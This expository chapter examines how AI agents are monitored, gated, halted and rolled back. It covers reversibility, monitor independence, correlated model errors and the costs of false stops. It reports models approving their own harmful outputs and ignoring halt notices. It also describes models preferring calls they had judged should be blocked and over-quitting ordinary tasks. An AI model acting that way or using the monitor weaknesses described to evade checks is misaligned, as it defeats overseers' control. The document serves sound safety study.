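Stopping late does much less harm when the system can undo its actions, but this depends on what it saved beforehand. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that records each file's contents before changing it. This record misses changes that a shell command makes indirectly, such as when installing a package rewrites a project file. OpenDev therefore also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

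Restoring files alone can leave other data inconsistent. If an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, removing the file leaves an entry that points to nothing. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that returns the files and the database to the same earlier point. The system doesn't roll back the agent's own record of events, so the agent still has a record that the attempt failed.

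None of these systems can recall an email. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before each destructive action to reverse it, but exempts messages and requests to outside services, and recommends human approval when those are irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and that even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent's own system. The survey covers only research papers, so products such as Railway's may be further ahead.

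A developer who can't make every action reversible can still separate the reversible actions from the irreversible ones. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as reversible if a second action restores the world exactly. For example, an agent can undo creating a file by deleting it. It can undo deleting a file only if somebody has kept a copy, because it can't re-create the contents from the file name.

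Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore make an action's class depend on its settings and on what the system has saved. They sorted 536 tools into five levels and tested a guard that uses the levels to decide which actions need approval. In 2,158 recorded runs, they could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard held the action for approval in all 29 cases. A simpler rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes, much like Lambert's, held it in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

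Such a classification would let a developer combine a monitor with a gate. The agent could continue as long as its actions were reversible, and the harness would hold an irreversible one until the monitor had caught up. The faster agent in the opening example would then wait 6 seconds at its fifth call instead of at every call, and the monitor's stop could no longer arrive too late to block that call.

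The arrangement fails if the harness wrongly labels an action as reversible, and people don't yet agree on the labels. For 118 of 481 tools, Waghmare and Sufi found that the supplied description conflicted with their own rating. A reviewer working with AI help settled on ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those matched Waghmare and Sufi's.

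## How independent must the check be?

A check that finishes in time adds little if it repeats the agent's mistake. A second model might do this if it read the same stale note about exports-old. The usual advice is to make the check independent, but "independent" can refer to at least four properties, and a check can have some without the others.

### Four kinds of independence

A check has independent information if it reads something other than what the agent read. If the agent read a note, for example, the storage service's access log is independent evidence because the note's author did not influence it. Independent judgment means that the check does not make errors on the same cases as the agent. Two models can read different files and still make the same mistake, such as assuming that a folder is temporary because its name sounds temporary.

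A reviewer has authority if the agent must obey its verdict. If the reviewer refuses the deletion and the agent may go ahead anyway, the reviewer is only an adviser. The channel is the route from the verdict to the halt, and it is independent if the agent can't ignore or alter the signal. A company might give a reviewer the final decision but have the harness read the verdict from a file that the agent can edit. The reviewer then has formal authority, but the agent controls the channel because it can change a refusal to an approval before the harness reads it.

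Independence of judgment closely resembles stochastic independence in the race model, where the go and stop times on a given trial are unrelated. A positive correlation between those times makes stopping more reliable, but positively correlated errors in an agent and its check make the check less effective, because it has to be right exactly when the agent is wrong.

Context independence is less closely related to having an independent channel. It means that the stop signal does not affect the go process. A channel is independent if the agent does not affect the stop signal. The race model does not require an independent channel as a separate condition, because a participant can't change the tone that the experimenter plays as the stop signal.

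A check's authority to block an action has no counterpart in the race model, where a stop process that finishes first prevents the action by definition. The closest equivalent is the weak stops that Bissett and colleagues proposed. Independence of information has no direct counterpart either, because the arrow and the stop signal are separate stimuli by design. This independence matters a great deal for AI checks because shared evidence is a common cause of shared errors.

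### What a second check is worth

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that two safeguards both miss the same harmful input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, this rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The second check then misses 55 per cent of the cases the first has missed, instead of 10 per cent.

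The correlated check is still useful because it catches nearly half of the harmful actions that get past the first. But an independent check that missed half of all harmful actions would do slightly better, letting 5 per cent through. A developer can therefore gain more by choosing a second check whose errors are unrelated to the first's than by choosing one with a low error rate.

Chemical engineers count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it would work regardless of what started the accident and whether other safeguards had failed. If a tank's control system, high-level alarm and shutdown valve all rely on one level sensor, a stuck sensor disables all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators.

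A shared cause of failure limits what extra checks can achieve. Suppose something defeats every check on about 5.3 per cent of harmful actions, and each check independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. Each check alone then misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and two together miss 5.5 per cent, as in the calculation above.

| Number of checks | All miss, independent errors | All miss, common cause |
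|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.3% |

The floor works like the one that trigger failures create in the race model. Adding more checks of the same kind can't lower it.

Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2001 that the reliability of a redundant system depends on how often its parts fail together. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini extended the argument to security, where an attacker can search for a weakness that the parts share. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that developers usually stack AI safeguards because they look different, without measuring whether they fail on different inputs.

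### Models that make the same mistakes

The obvious way to get a different judgment is to use a different model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much this helps by comparing the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement is misleading, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. They therefore used a corrected score:

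κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Such a pair scores zero, and two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

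*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, but so were accurate models from different companies.

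Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They measured how alike two models were with a compression program, which shrinks two texts more together than separately if the texts share patterns. The corrected score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the most alike pairs and 0.086 for the least alike, which is still above chance.

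Similarity in meaning between the models' answers made almost no difference by itself (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar). A developer who picks a second model because it expresses different ideas may therefore gain little. These scores are not the ρ in the formula for two checks, so inserting them there would not give a joint miss rate.

Shared errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so the correct minority often lost.

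*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors on requests to a model, which are closer to an agent's tool calls than exam questions are. The monitors mostly flagged requests that the protected model would have refused anyway, largely because both treated explicit wording as a sign of harm. A monitor can therefore score well on a benchmark while preventing little harm. The paper recommends measuring how many harmful requests a monitor catches among those the model would answer. Its tests used single requests in English, and much of its evidence about the cause comes from one protected model.

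### Models judging their own work

An agent can also check itself, which takes few extra resources because it needs no second model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated the same actions when the user presented them in a fresh conversation and when they appeared in the model's own current or earlier reply.

The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it was in their own reply. In a coding test, models rating patches in a fresh conversation scored the working patch above the faulty one in about 99 per cent of pairs. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated a patch from its previous reply, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions when the code was their own. Claude Opus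 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 in the original conversation.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action it was checking. Developers who test a self-check on a fixed set of examples will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works.

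Running the check in a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, but the model still has the same blind spots. Switching to a related model may not remove them either. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked as correct 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges they tested favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

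Probes depend on the model they guard, because they read its activations, but they can still complement other checks. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the better external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Pairing the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two external classifiers.

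The comparison has two weaknesses: it measures the correlation between scores, not between misses, and the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data. It also concerns whether two checks are independent of each other, not whether a check is independent of the agent. If an agent has mistaken exports-old for rubbish, its activations may contain no sign of danger for a probe to find.

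### Reading different evidence

Giving models different evidence can help more than using different models. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied twelve small payment-approval models from four families. Each model read one of three sources, such as the invoice, the company's own record of the supplier or the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved used one source and fooled only the models that read it. Three models that read the same forged invoice therefore provide only one independent check.

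Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments. The best rule based on the number of votes blocked 7.4 per cent and was no safer.

The two-source rule failed against one attack, which made so many models refuse a correct payment that only readers of a single source still approved it. As a result, no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could handle every attack in the study. Adding a simple program that compared the payment details field by field restored a workable rule, because nobody can persuade such a program with text. Payments suit this approach unusually well because a company has records to compare an invoice with, but it may have no record of what an old folder is for.

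Sometimes a check needs evidence that someone must first create. To find out whether a system leaks one customer's data to another, a tester can change the first customer's data, run the system again and see whether the second customer's results change. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested monitors on properties of this kind. They were right 50.4 per cent of the time when they had to imagine the second run, which is no better than chance, and 90.0 per cent of the time when they were given a real one. A second opinion based only on the first run would not have supplied the missing evidence.

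### What auto mode's classifier cannot see

Auto mode applies independence of information differently, showing its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text because a model can write persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because attackers plant instructions in them. If a file tells an agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can refuse the call without reading the file, since the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

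The classifier cannot trace where the agent's choices came from. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one the agent invented. In the storage example, the classifier's input shows that the agent listed the contents of exports-old, but not what the list contained. An agent that had found 4,000 duplicate log files there would look the same as one that had found the contracts.

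When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The test set is small, so the measured differences are less certain than the reasons for expecting them.

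### Should the check know what the agent knows?

A check that has too little information will make mistakes. The same deletion can be routine or disastrous depending on what is in the folder. Reading the agent's reasoning can also reveal a harmful purpose behind a series of harmless-looking calls, which a check limited to actions would miss. Anthropic describes monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. A weaker model chosen as the check because it makes different errors may also not understand what a more capable agent is doing.

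Anything the agent writes can carry the agent's mistake into the check. In Zanolini's study, a payment agent attached a short justification to each payment, and every model could read this text whatever its source. Notes planted there made models from every small family refuse correct payments. When Zanolini hid the justification, their error rates fell almost to the normal level. The three most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, ignored nearly all such notes even when they could read them, so the argument for hiding an agent's text is weaker when the check is a strong model.

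Much of this conflict disappears if the check gets the facts without the agent's account of them. In earlier tests, extra context helped mostly by supplying such facts. Auto mode missed fewer attacks once Anthropic told its classifier whether a code repository was public, and Caper's approving model blocked far fewer harmless commands when it received a report of what each command had done in a sandbox. For exports-old, the harness could fetch the list of files and their dates directly from the storage service. The check would then have as much information about the folder as the agent has, without the stale note or the conclusion the agent drew from it.

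This doesn't work for examining motives, because only the agent's reasoning shows why it chose the folder. A company that wants to examine motives has to let some monitor read that reasoning. It can keep the monitor separate from the gate and let it only raise alarms, so that persuasive reasoning can't get an action approved.

### Knowing better and acting anyway

Even a correct verdict prevents nothing unless it affects the action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that an agent's own verdict automatically affects its actions, using three open models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2.

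Each scenario described a task in a simulated workspace and a tool call that would work but would break a stated policy. The researchers asked the model either to judge the call, answering "allow" or "block", or to choose its next call from several options. Qwen correctly judged that the call should be blocked, yet still preferred to make it, in 16 of the 60 test scenarios. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

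Chen and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models lose the relevant information by the time they choose. They trained a probe on the models' activations during the judgment and applied it to their activations during the choice. The probe still distinguished permitted calls from forbidden ones well above chance, so the information was still present in the activations.

They then tested whether the judgment controlled the choice by pushing the model's activations. A push derived from the judgment question reliably moved the model's verdict towards "block", and a push derived from the choice question moved its preference away from the forbidden call. During the choice, the judgment push had only 2.1 per cent as much effect as the choice push in Qwen, 3.6 per cent in Gemma and 1.0 per cent in Mistral, and in Gemma the effect was in the wrong direction. Its relative effect stayed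 below 11 per cent at every strength they tried.

The result was similar when the model judged and then chose within one text. A push that strongly favored "block" during the judgment changed the later choice no more reliably than a random push. But when the researchers wrote the verdict "BLOCK" into the prompt, all three models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden call. The verdict from outside influenced the choice far more than the internal state behind the model's own verdict.

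The experiment measured the probability the models assigned to each call, not which calls they carried out, and these models are much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the results undermine the common inference that a model will avoid an action it can recognize as dangerous, so training an agent to criticize itself better may not make it safer.

### Warnings with no power to halt

Software can have the same fault in plain sight. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, studied agents that draft a plan, audit it for danger and revise it. If d is the chance that the audit flags a dangerous plan and e is the chance that the harness halts after a flag, then in the simplest case

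P(harm) = 1 − d × e

When e is zero, a better auditor makes no difference. Wang inspected five widely used agent designs, including LangChain and AutoGen, and found that all treated the audit as advice.

Wang then ran the same auditor in two modes. When the harness only logged the warnings, 48.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. When any warning ended the run, 10.8 per cent succeeded, and at most 2 per cent succeeded against each of five commercial models. The harness also ended about 1.6 per cent of harmless tasks.

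The first mode was designed to ignore warnings, so the experiment measures the effect of a missing connection, not how often agents disregard advice. The formula is also too simple. Using Wang's estimate of about 0.71 for d, it predicts harm in every case without halting and in 29 per cent of cases with halting. The actual rates were much lower, and Wang attributes the difference in the first mode to agents that stopped or gave up by themselves.

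A separate comparison seems to contradict the case for independent judgment. With halting turned on, 10.3 per cent of attacks succeeded when a model from another company did the audit, compared with 4.5 per cent when the model audited itself. Wang attributes this to blind spots that the companies' models share, but did not measure them. All the failures of the cross-company audit occurred with just one of the three models tested, so a fault in that pairing could explain the result.

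In a larger test with 200 tasks, 31.7 per cent of attacks on Grok-4.3 succeeded even though the model's verdicts could halt a task, because the harness could not interpret many of its warnings. Wang trained a small model to read unclear verdicts. It reduced successful attacks in such cases to 0.71 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for fixed rules, but with one type of unclear verdict it also halted every harmless task. A simpler remedy is to require a one-word answer, as auto mode's first stage does, and to treat anything else as a refusal.

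A single system can issue both binding and advisory verdicts, as auto mode does. When the classifier refuses a tool call, the harness won't run it, but the accompanying instruction not to look for a way around the refusal is only a request to the agent. The classifier can also block a task that one agent hands to another, but when the second agent returns its results, the classifier can only attach a warning to them.

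### Separate until the verdict

The agent should also have no say in whether the check starts. If the agent has to request the review, the reviewer can't catch dangers the agent misses, however different its judgment is from the agent's. Suppose an agent notices 60 per cent of dangerous actions and requests a review of each, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those it receives. The reviewer then stops 54 per cent of dangerous actions. If the harness instead sends it every action of a risky type, it stops 90 per cent. The additional actions it stops are all ones in which the agent saw no danger, such as the deletion of exports-old.

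A completely separate check would be useless, however, because a stop has to affect the action eventually. The network that Boucher and colleagues built is a better model, because its stop unit acts on the go unit late but strongly. A check on an agent can likewise have its own trigger and reach a verdict on its own evidence, with the harness enforcing the result. Enforcement matters because most agents in Munirathinam's experiments carried on after a halt notice unless the harness enforced it.

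In the storage example, the harness would hold any bulk deletion, fetch the file list and access dates itself, and send them with the user's request to a model from another developer. It would run the command only if that model answered with a plain "allow". The contracts might still be lost if nobody had opened them since the migration. The access dates would then support the stale note, and the checking model could reach the same wrong conclusion without reading the note.

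## What a stop costs and what it leaves behind

A check can be right about almost every action and still interrupt most long tasks. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. If such errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run includes at least one false stop is

P(at least one false stop) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a check wrongly stops 0.4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is 18 per cent over 50 actions, 55 per cent over 200 and 98 per cent over 1,000.

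Real errors probably cluster. A classifier that misreads what a user has agreed to may block several related actions in one session and none in the next. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto found a block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. Independent false stops alone would produce that figure if every session had about 26 reviewed actions. But some of the blocks were presumably correct, and Anthropic did not publish the length of the sessions, so the figure isn't enough to work out how much the errors cluster.

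### Rare harm and frequent alarms

If harmful actions are rare enough, most blocks are mistakes. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate holds. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful, and auto mode blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so only about 2 per cent of its blocks are correct.

The harm rate here is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, 17 per cent of blocks would be correct, compared with 68 per cent if one in 100 were harmful.

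The same arithmetic shows why a first filter that uses little compute needs a second check. The table applies two sets of error rates to the million actions in the example, one for auto mode's first stage alone, which blocks when in doubt, and one for both stages together.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked (of 100) | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 85,000 | 4,000 |
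| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage examines only the 8.5 per cent of actions that the first stage flags. It clears about 81,000 harmless actions and lets through about ten harmful ones. Without the second stage, all of these would be stopped. If each false stop took a minute to deal with, the 81,000 would take 1,350 hours, or about 130 hours for each extra harmful action prevented. That might be worthwhile if the typical harm were the loss of a live database, but users would probably turn off a check that interrupted one action in twelve.

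A developer can also raise the share of correct blocks by sending fewer harmless actions to the check. In OpenAI's example, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. If the one harmful action were among those 720, and auto mode's error rates applied to them, about 22 per cent of blocks would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because harmless actions that leave a sandbox look riskier than most and would cause more false stops.

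### Losing a step or losing a task

An agent in auto mode can carry on after a false stop, so it usually loses one step. If every false stop ended the run, 55 per cent of harmless 200-action runs would fail.

An early veto makes only one decision per task, but a wrong refusal loses the whole task. Suppose a task saves an employee two hours and a blocked step takes one minute to resolve. With the gate, a run of 200 actions then loses less than a minute to false stops on average. An early veto that wrongly refused 5 per cent of such requests would lose an average of six minutes per task. It would have to wrongly refuse no more than about 0.7 per cent to match the gate.

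The averages also don't show which users are affected. The gate's false stops cause small delays in many runs, while an early veto leaves a few users with nothing. The same users may be refused repeatedly, such as security researchers whose ordinary questions resemble attacks.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, treats excessive caution as a failure with serious downsides. Its examples include refusing a reasonable request because of very unlikely harms, and asking more questions than a simple agent task needs. The constitution also describes pausing or stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful. That usually holds before an agent starts work, but less reliably once it has changed something.

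### Telling agents they may stop

Developers can also give an agent permission to stop on its own by adding only a few sentences to its instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

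Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One did not mention quitting, and another only said that the agent could quit. The strictest required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information, unless it could first find a safe action or safely learn more. In the Bitcoin example, an agent told only that it could quit noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. Under the strictest instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

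Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01, while the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most under the strict instructions. It quit 72 per cent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness.

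The small average loss of helpfulness is partly misleading because it includes several open models that seldom quit, and the open models as a group became slightly more helpful. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 among the six proprietary models, which quit more often. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.31, from 1.16 to 0.85.

A more serious limitation is that ToolEmu uses scenarios built to make failures likely, so quitting was often the right decision. An agent that quit 72 per cent of ordinary tasks would be of little use. To measure false stops, a test also needs cases in which the agent should continue.

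### When stopping and continuing look alike

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from industrial data analysis. An agent investigates a manufacturing problem in stages, and each stage depends on earlier results. For example, the agent has to confirm that a measuring gauge is reliable before it analyzes the measurements. A gauge passes if it accounts for no more than 30 per cent of the variation in a study and can distinguish at least five levels. If the gauge fails, the later analysis is invalid however carefully the agent does it.

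The benchmark has 97 tasks from 15 industrial cases. At 40 decision points, the researchers created versions of the same task that differ only in their data. In one version the gauge passes and the agent should continue, while in another it fails and the agent should stop or change course. An agent that always stops or always continues therefore gets one version in each pair wrong.

On average, 13 models made the right choice 92 per cent of the time when they should have continued, but only 19 per cent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Missing information explains only part of this. In 272 of those stop-or-change cases, the agent had reported the relevant result correctly, yet it made the wrong choice in 201 of them. Like the models in *Says Block, Still Acts*, these agents often had the right judgment available but did not act on it.

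The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents, without knowing which agent wrote each one, were more lenient. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47 per cent of cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course.

Peng and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions stating that stopping at a failed precondition counted as a complete answer and that continuing past one would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82 to 67 per cent. People make a similar trade when they slow down on every trial because a stop signal might come.

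The trade looks better in percentages than in counts. Each full set of tasks contains 52 decisions to stop or change course and 248 to continue, so GPT-6 Astra gained about 29 correct decisions of the first kind and lost about 37 of the second. Some of the losses may not be false stops, because an agent can also take a wrong branch or fail to reach a later decision. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed stop did more damage than a wrong turn on a sound project. In most agent work, steps that should not go ahead are much rarer than the roughly one in six here, which makes the trade less favorable.

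Other models responded differently. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17 to 44 per cent on decisions to stop or change course, and its accuracy on decisions to continue stayed at 81 per cent. DeepSeek-v4-pro did not improve. In a follow-up on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues stated the rules about preconditions without mentioning whether stopping would count as completion. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy on stops by 25 percentage points and hardly changed its accuracy on decisions to continue, but it lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points. A developer therefore can't assume that wording that makes one model suitably cautious will do the same for another.

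Stopping in *DMAIC-Bench* is also unusually easy to do safely. The agent only analyzes data, so when it stops, nothing is left half built.

### Robots that stop midway

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers can train one to refuse a forbidden task, but testing the model from the start of the task doesn't show whether it would stop the robot midway. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator. The original model began each forbidden task, and a retrained model took over partway through. The early takeover came ten control steps after the robot first closed its gripper. The later one came halfway between that point and the end of the task.

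One retrained model had learned to return the robot's arm to its starting position. It reliably refused to turn on a stove when it controlled the robot from the start. But it turned the stove on in 97.5 per cent of runs when it took over early, and in every run when it took over later.

The same model never finished a forbidden task of placing a wine bottle on a rack, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have given it a perfect score. But 65 per cent of its later takeovers in that task involved a physical incident, such as dropping the bottle.

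Liu and colleagues then trained a model to hold still. They replaced every movement in recordings of the forbidden task with a command to keep the arm in place and leave the gripper as it was. They combined these with unaltered recordings of permitted tasks and gave both equal weight in training. The table compares this method with the original model and two alternatives, with results averaged over three groups of tasks.

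| What the model learned to do | Forbidden task completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Avoid the recorded movements | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Return to the starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| Hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

Teaching a model only what not to do made it useless for other work and did not prevent incidents. The holding model, which had something specific to do instead, kept nearly all of its other skills. It also resisted an attack in which a planted box was meant to trigger a forbidden movement. Several other methods blocked the attack too, but three of them still had physical incidents in 22.5 to 40 per cent of runs.

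The timing of the training examples mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues taught the model to hold only before the gripper closed, it refused the task at the start but still completed it after 99 to 100 per cent of takeovers. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, completion fell to 0.6 per cent. Qi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in chatbots, whose refusal training acted mainly on the first few words of a reply. Refusing at the start is therefore poor evidence that a model can stop midway.

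Even the holding model did not hold indefinitely, so a pause that is safe for a few seconds may not stay safe until a person arrives. In one task, the robot was not supposed to place a bowl on a plate, but it did so in 27.5 per cent of later takeovers. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, that share rose to 37.5 per cent, and the share in which the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end fell from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent.

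The experiments used one base model and no physical robots. Liu and colleagues also chose tasks in which a scripted hold worked safely, so the results don't show that holding is generally safe. A robot holding an unstable object, for example, may need to put it down. The training covered one forbidden task at a time, so an operator could not use it to halt just any task at will.

### Half-finished work in software

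Suppose an agent is converting a company's customer records to a new format when a monitor halts it with 60 per cent of them done. The company could have worked with all the records in either format, but its old program reads only the old format and its new program only the new one, so neither can now read all the records.

A gate can cause the same problem. If it allows the conversion but blocks the next command, which switches the company to the new program, the old program is left with records it can't read. The gate stopped the switch before it began, but the conversion had already changed the records. A false stop can therefore do much more harm than delaying the agent for the minute it takes to try again.

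Work may also continue after a stop. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the cancel buttons, time limits and approval steps in software frameworks for building agents. Some tool calls took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled or timed out. When a run paused and resumed, it could repeat an action from before the pause, which would mean paying twice if that action were a payment.

The frameworks' own controls differ in how reliably they can stop a run. *Airlock* (2026) notes that cancelling a run in LangGraph stops the program that is doing the work, but a tool call may already have started. CrewAI has limits on time and number of steps but no command to stop or cancel. A2A, a standard for agents that give each other tasks, offers cancellation but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

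Killing the program outright can cause other problems. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a run that ended just after taking a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from using the same resource. The lock remained, and the agent's command kept running. Somebody who restarted the agent might then find the resource locked while the old command was still changing it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting an agent's last messages does not undo its changes to files or its requests to outside services. The server that runs the model also stores intermediate results to save computation, so traces of the deleted messages can remain there. In 25 of 63 audited cases, leftover results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the text was no longer in the request.

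### What a safe fallback needs

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a safe state. According to *The Law of Stop*, the requirement does not specify what counts as safe. The analysis covers 40 laws and other governance documents, only seven of which contain binding requirements for stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

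Older machines show why it matters how a system is stopped. Almost anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, but a sudden stop can injure riders. *The Law of Stop* contrasts the escalator with a process plant, where a shutdown has to follow a sequence.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an agent ordered to pause must make no further changes, hold or cancel any waiting operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. It fails the test if it acknowledges the order but keeps calling tools, or if it runs one more waiting operation before it pauses.

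Since an agent may ignore an order to pause, the harness should enforce as much of the pause as possible. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, suggest an order for replacing one run with another. The system first withdraws the old run's permission to publish results, then limits the work it still has to finish, and then certifies which completed work the new run may inherit. Withdrawing permission first prevents the old run from affecting the application while the system cleans up.

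The new run also needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends one message for a tool call that never ran and another for a call that started but did not finish. If the customer-record agent is told only that its command "failed", it might convert some records a second time. The harness described in the paper still had no solution for ensuring that the model is told only what is true after a stop.

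The best fallback depends on how far the work has gone. A conversion that has barely begun is probably easiest to reverse, while one that is nearly complete and sound may be safer to finish. Pausing halfway is reasonable only if the company can do without the records for a while. A developer must prepare these options beforehand, for example by saving a copy or staging the changes.

One option is to convert the records in batches, each of which leaves the database usable, and to stop only between batches. This requires a program that can read both formats during the conversion. It also delays the stop, by up to 20 seconds if a batch takes 20 seconds. Smaller batches shorten the wait but need more bookkeeping. If the current batch is destroying data, the harness should interrupt it immediately and restore the saved copy.

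### Clean refusals and informed stops

An early veto avoids this work. A robot that refuses before it closes its gripper can't drop the bottle, and a company whose agent never began the conversion still has records it can use. An early veto helps most when a half-finished action is dangerous and no safe fallback exists.

In *DMAIC-Bench*, however, an early veto would have no basis, because the agent has to analyze the data to discover which preconditions fail. Of the 97 tasks, 48 should run to the end, 18 should change course and 31 should stop. Vetoing all of them at the start would prevent every invalid analysis, but it would also block the 48 sound projects and lose useful results from the other 49, such as learning that a gauge is unreliable.

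A later check can let all 97 tasks begin and stop only those whose results justify stopping them. Because those tasks have already begun, stopping one always leaves unfinished work to deal with. In data analysis, that may be only an incomplete report. In the record conversion, the developer has to pay for copies, staging and recovery tests even if the check never stops a run.
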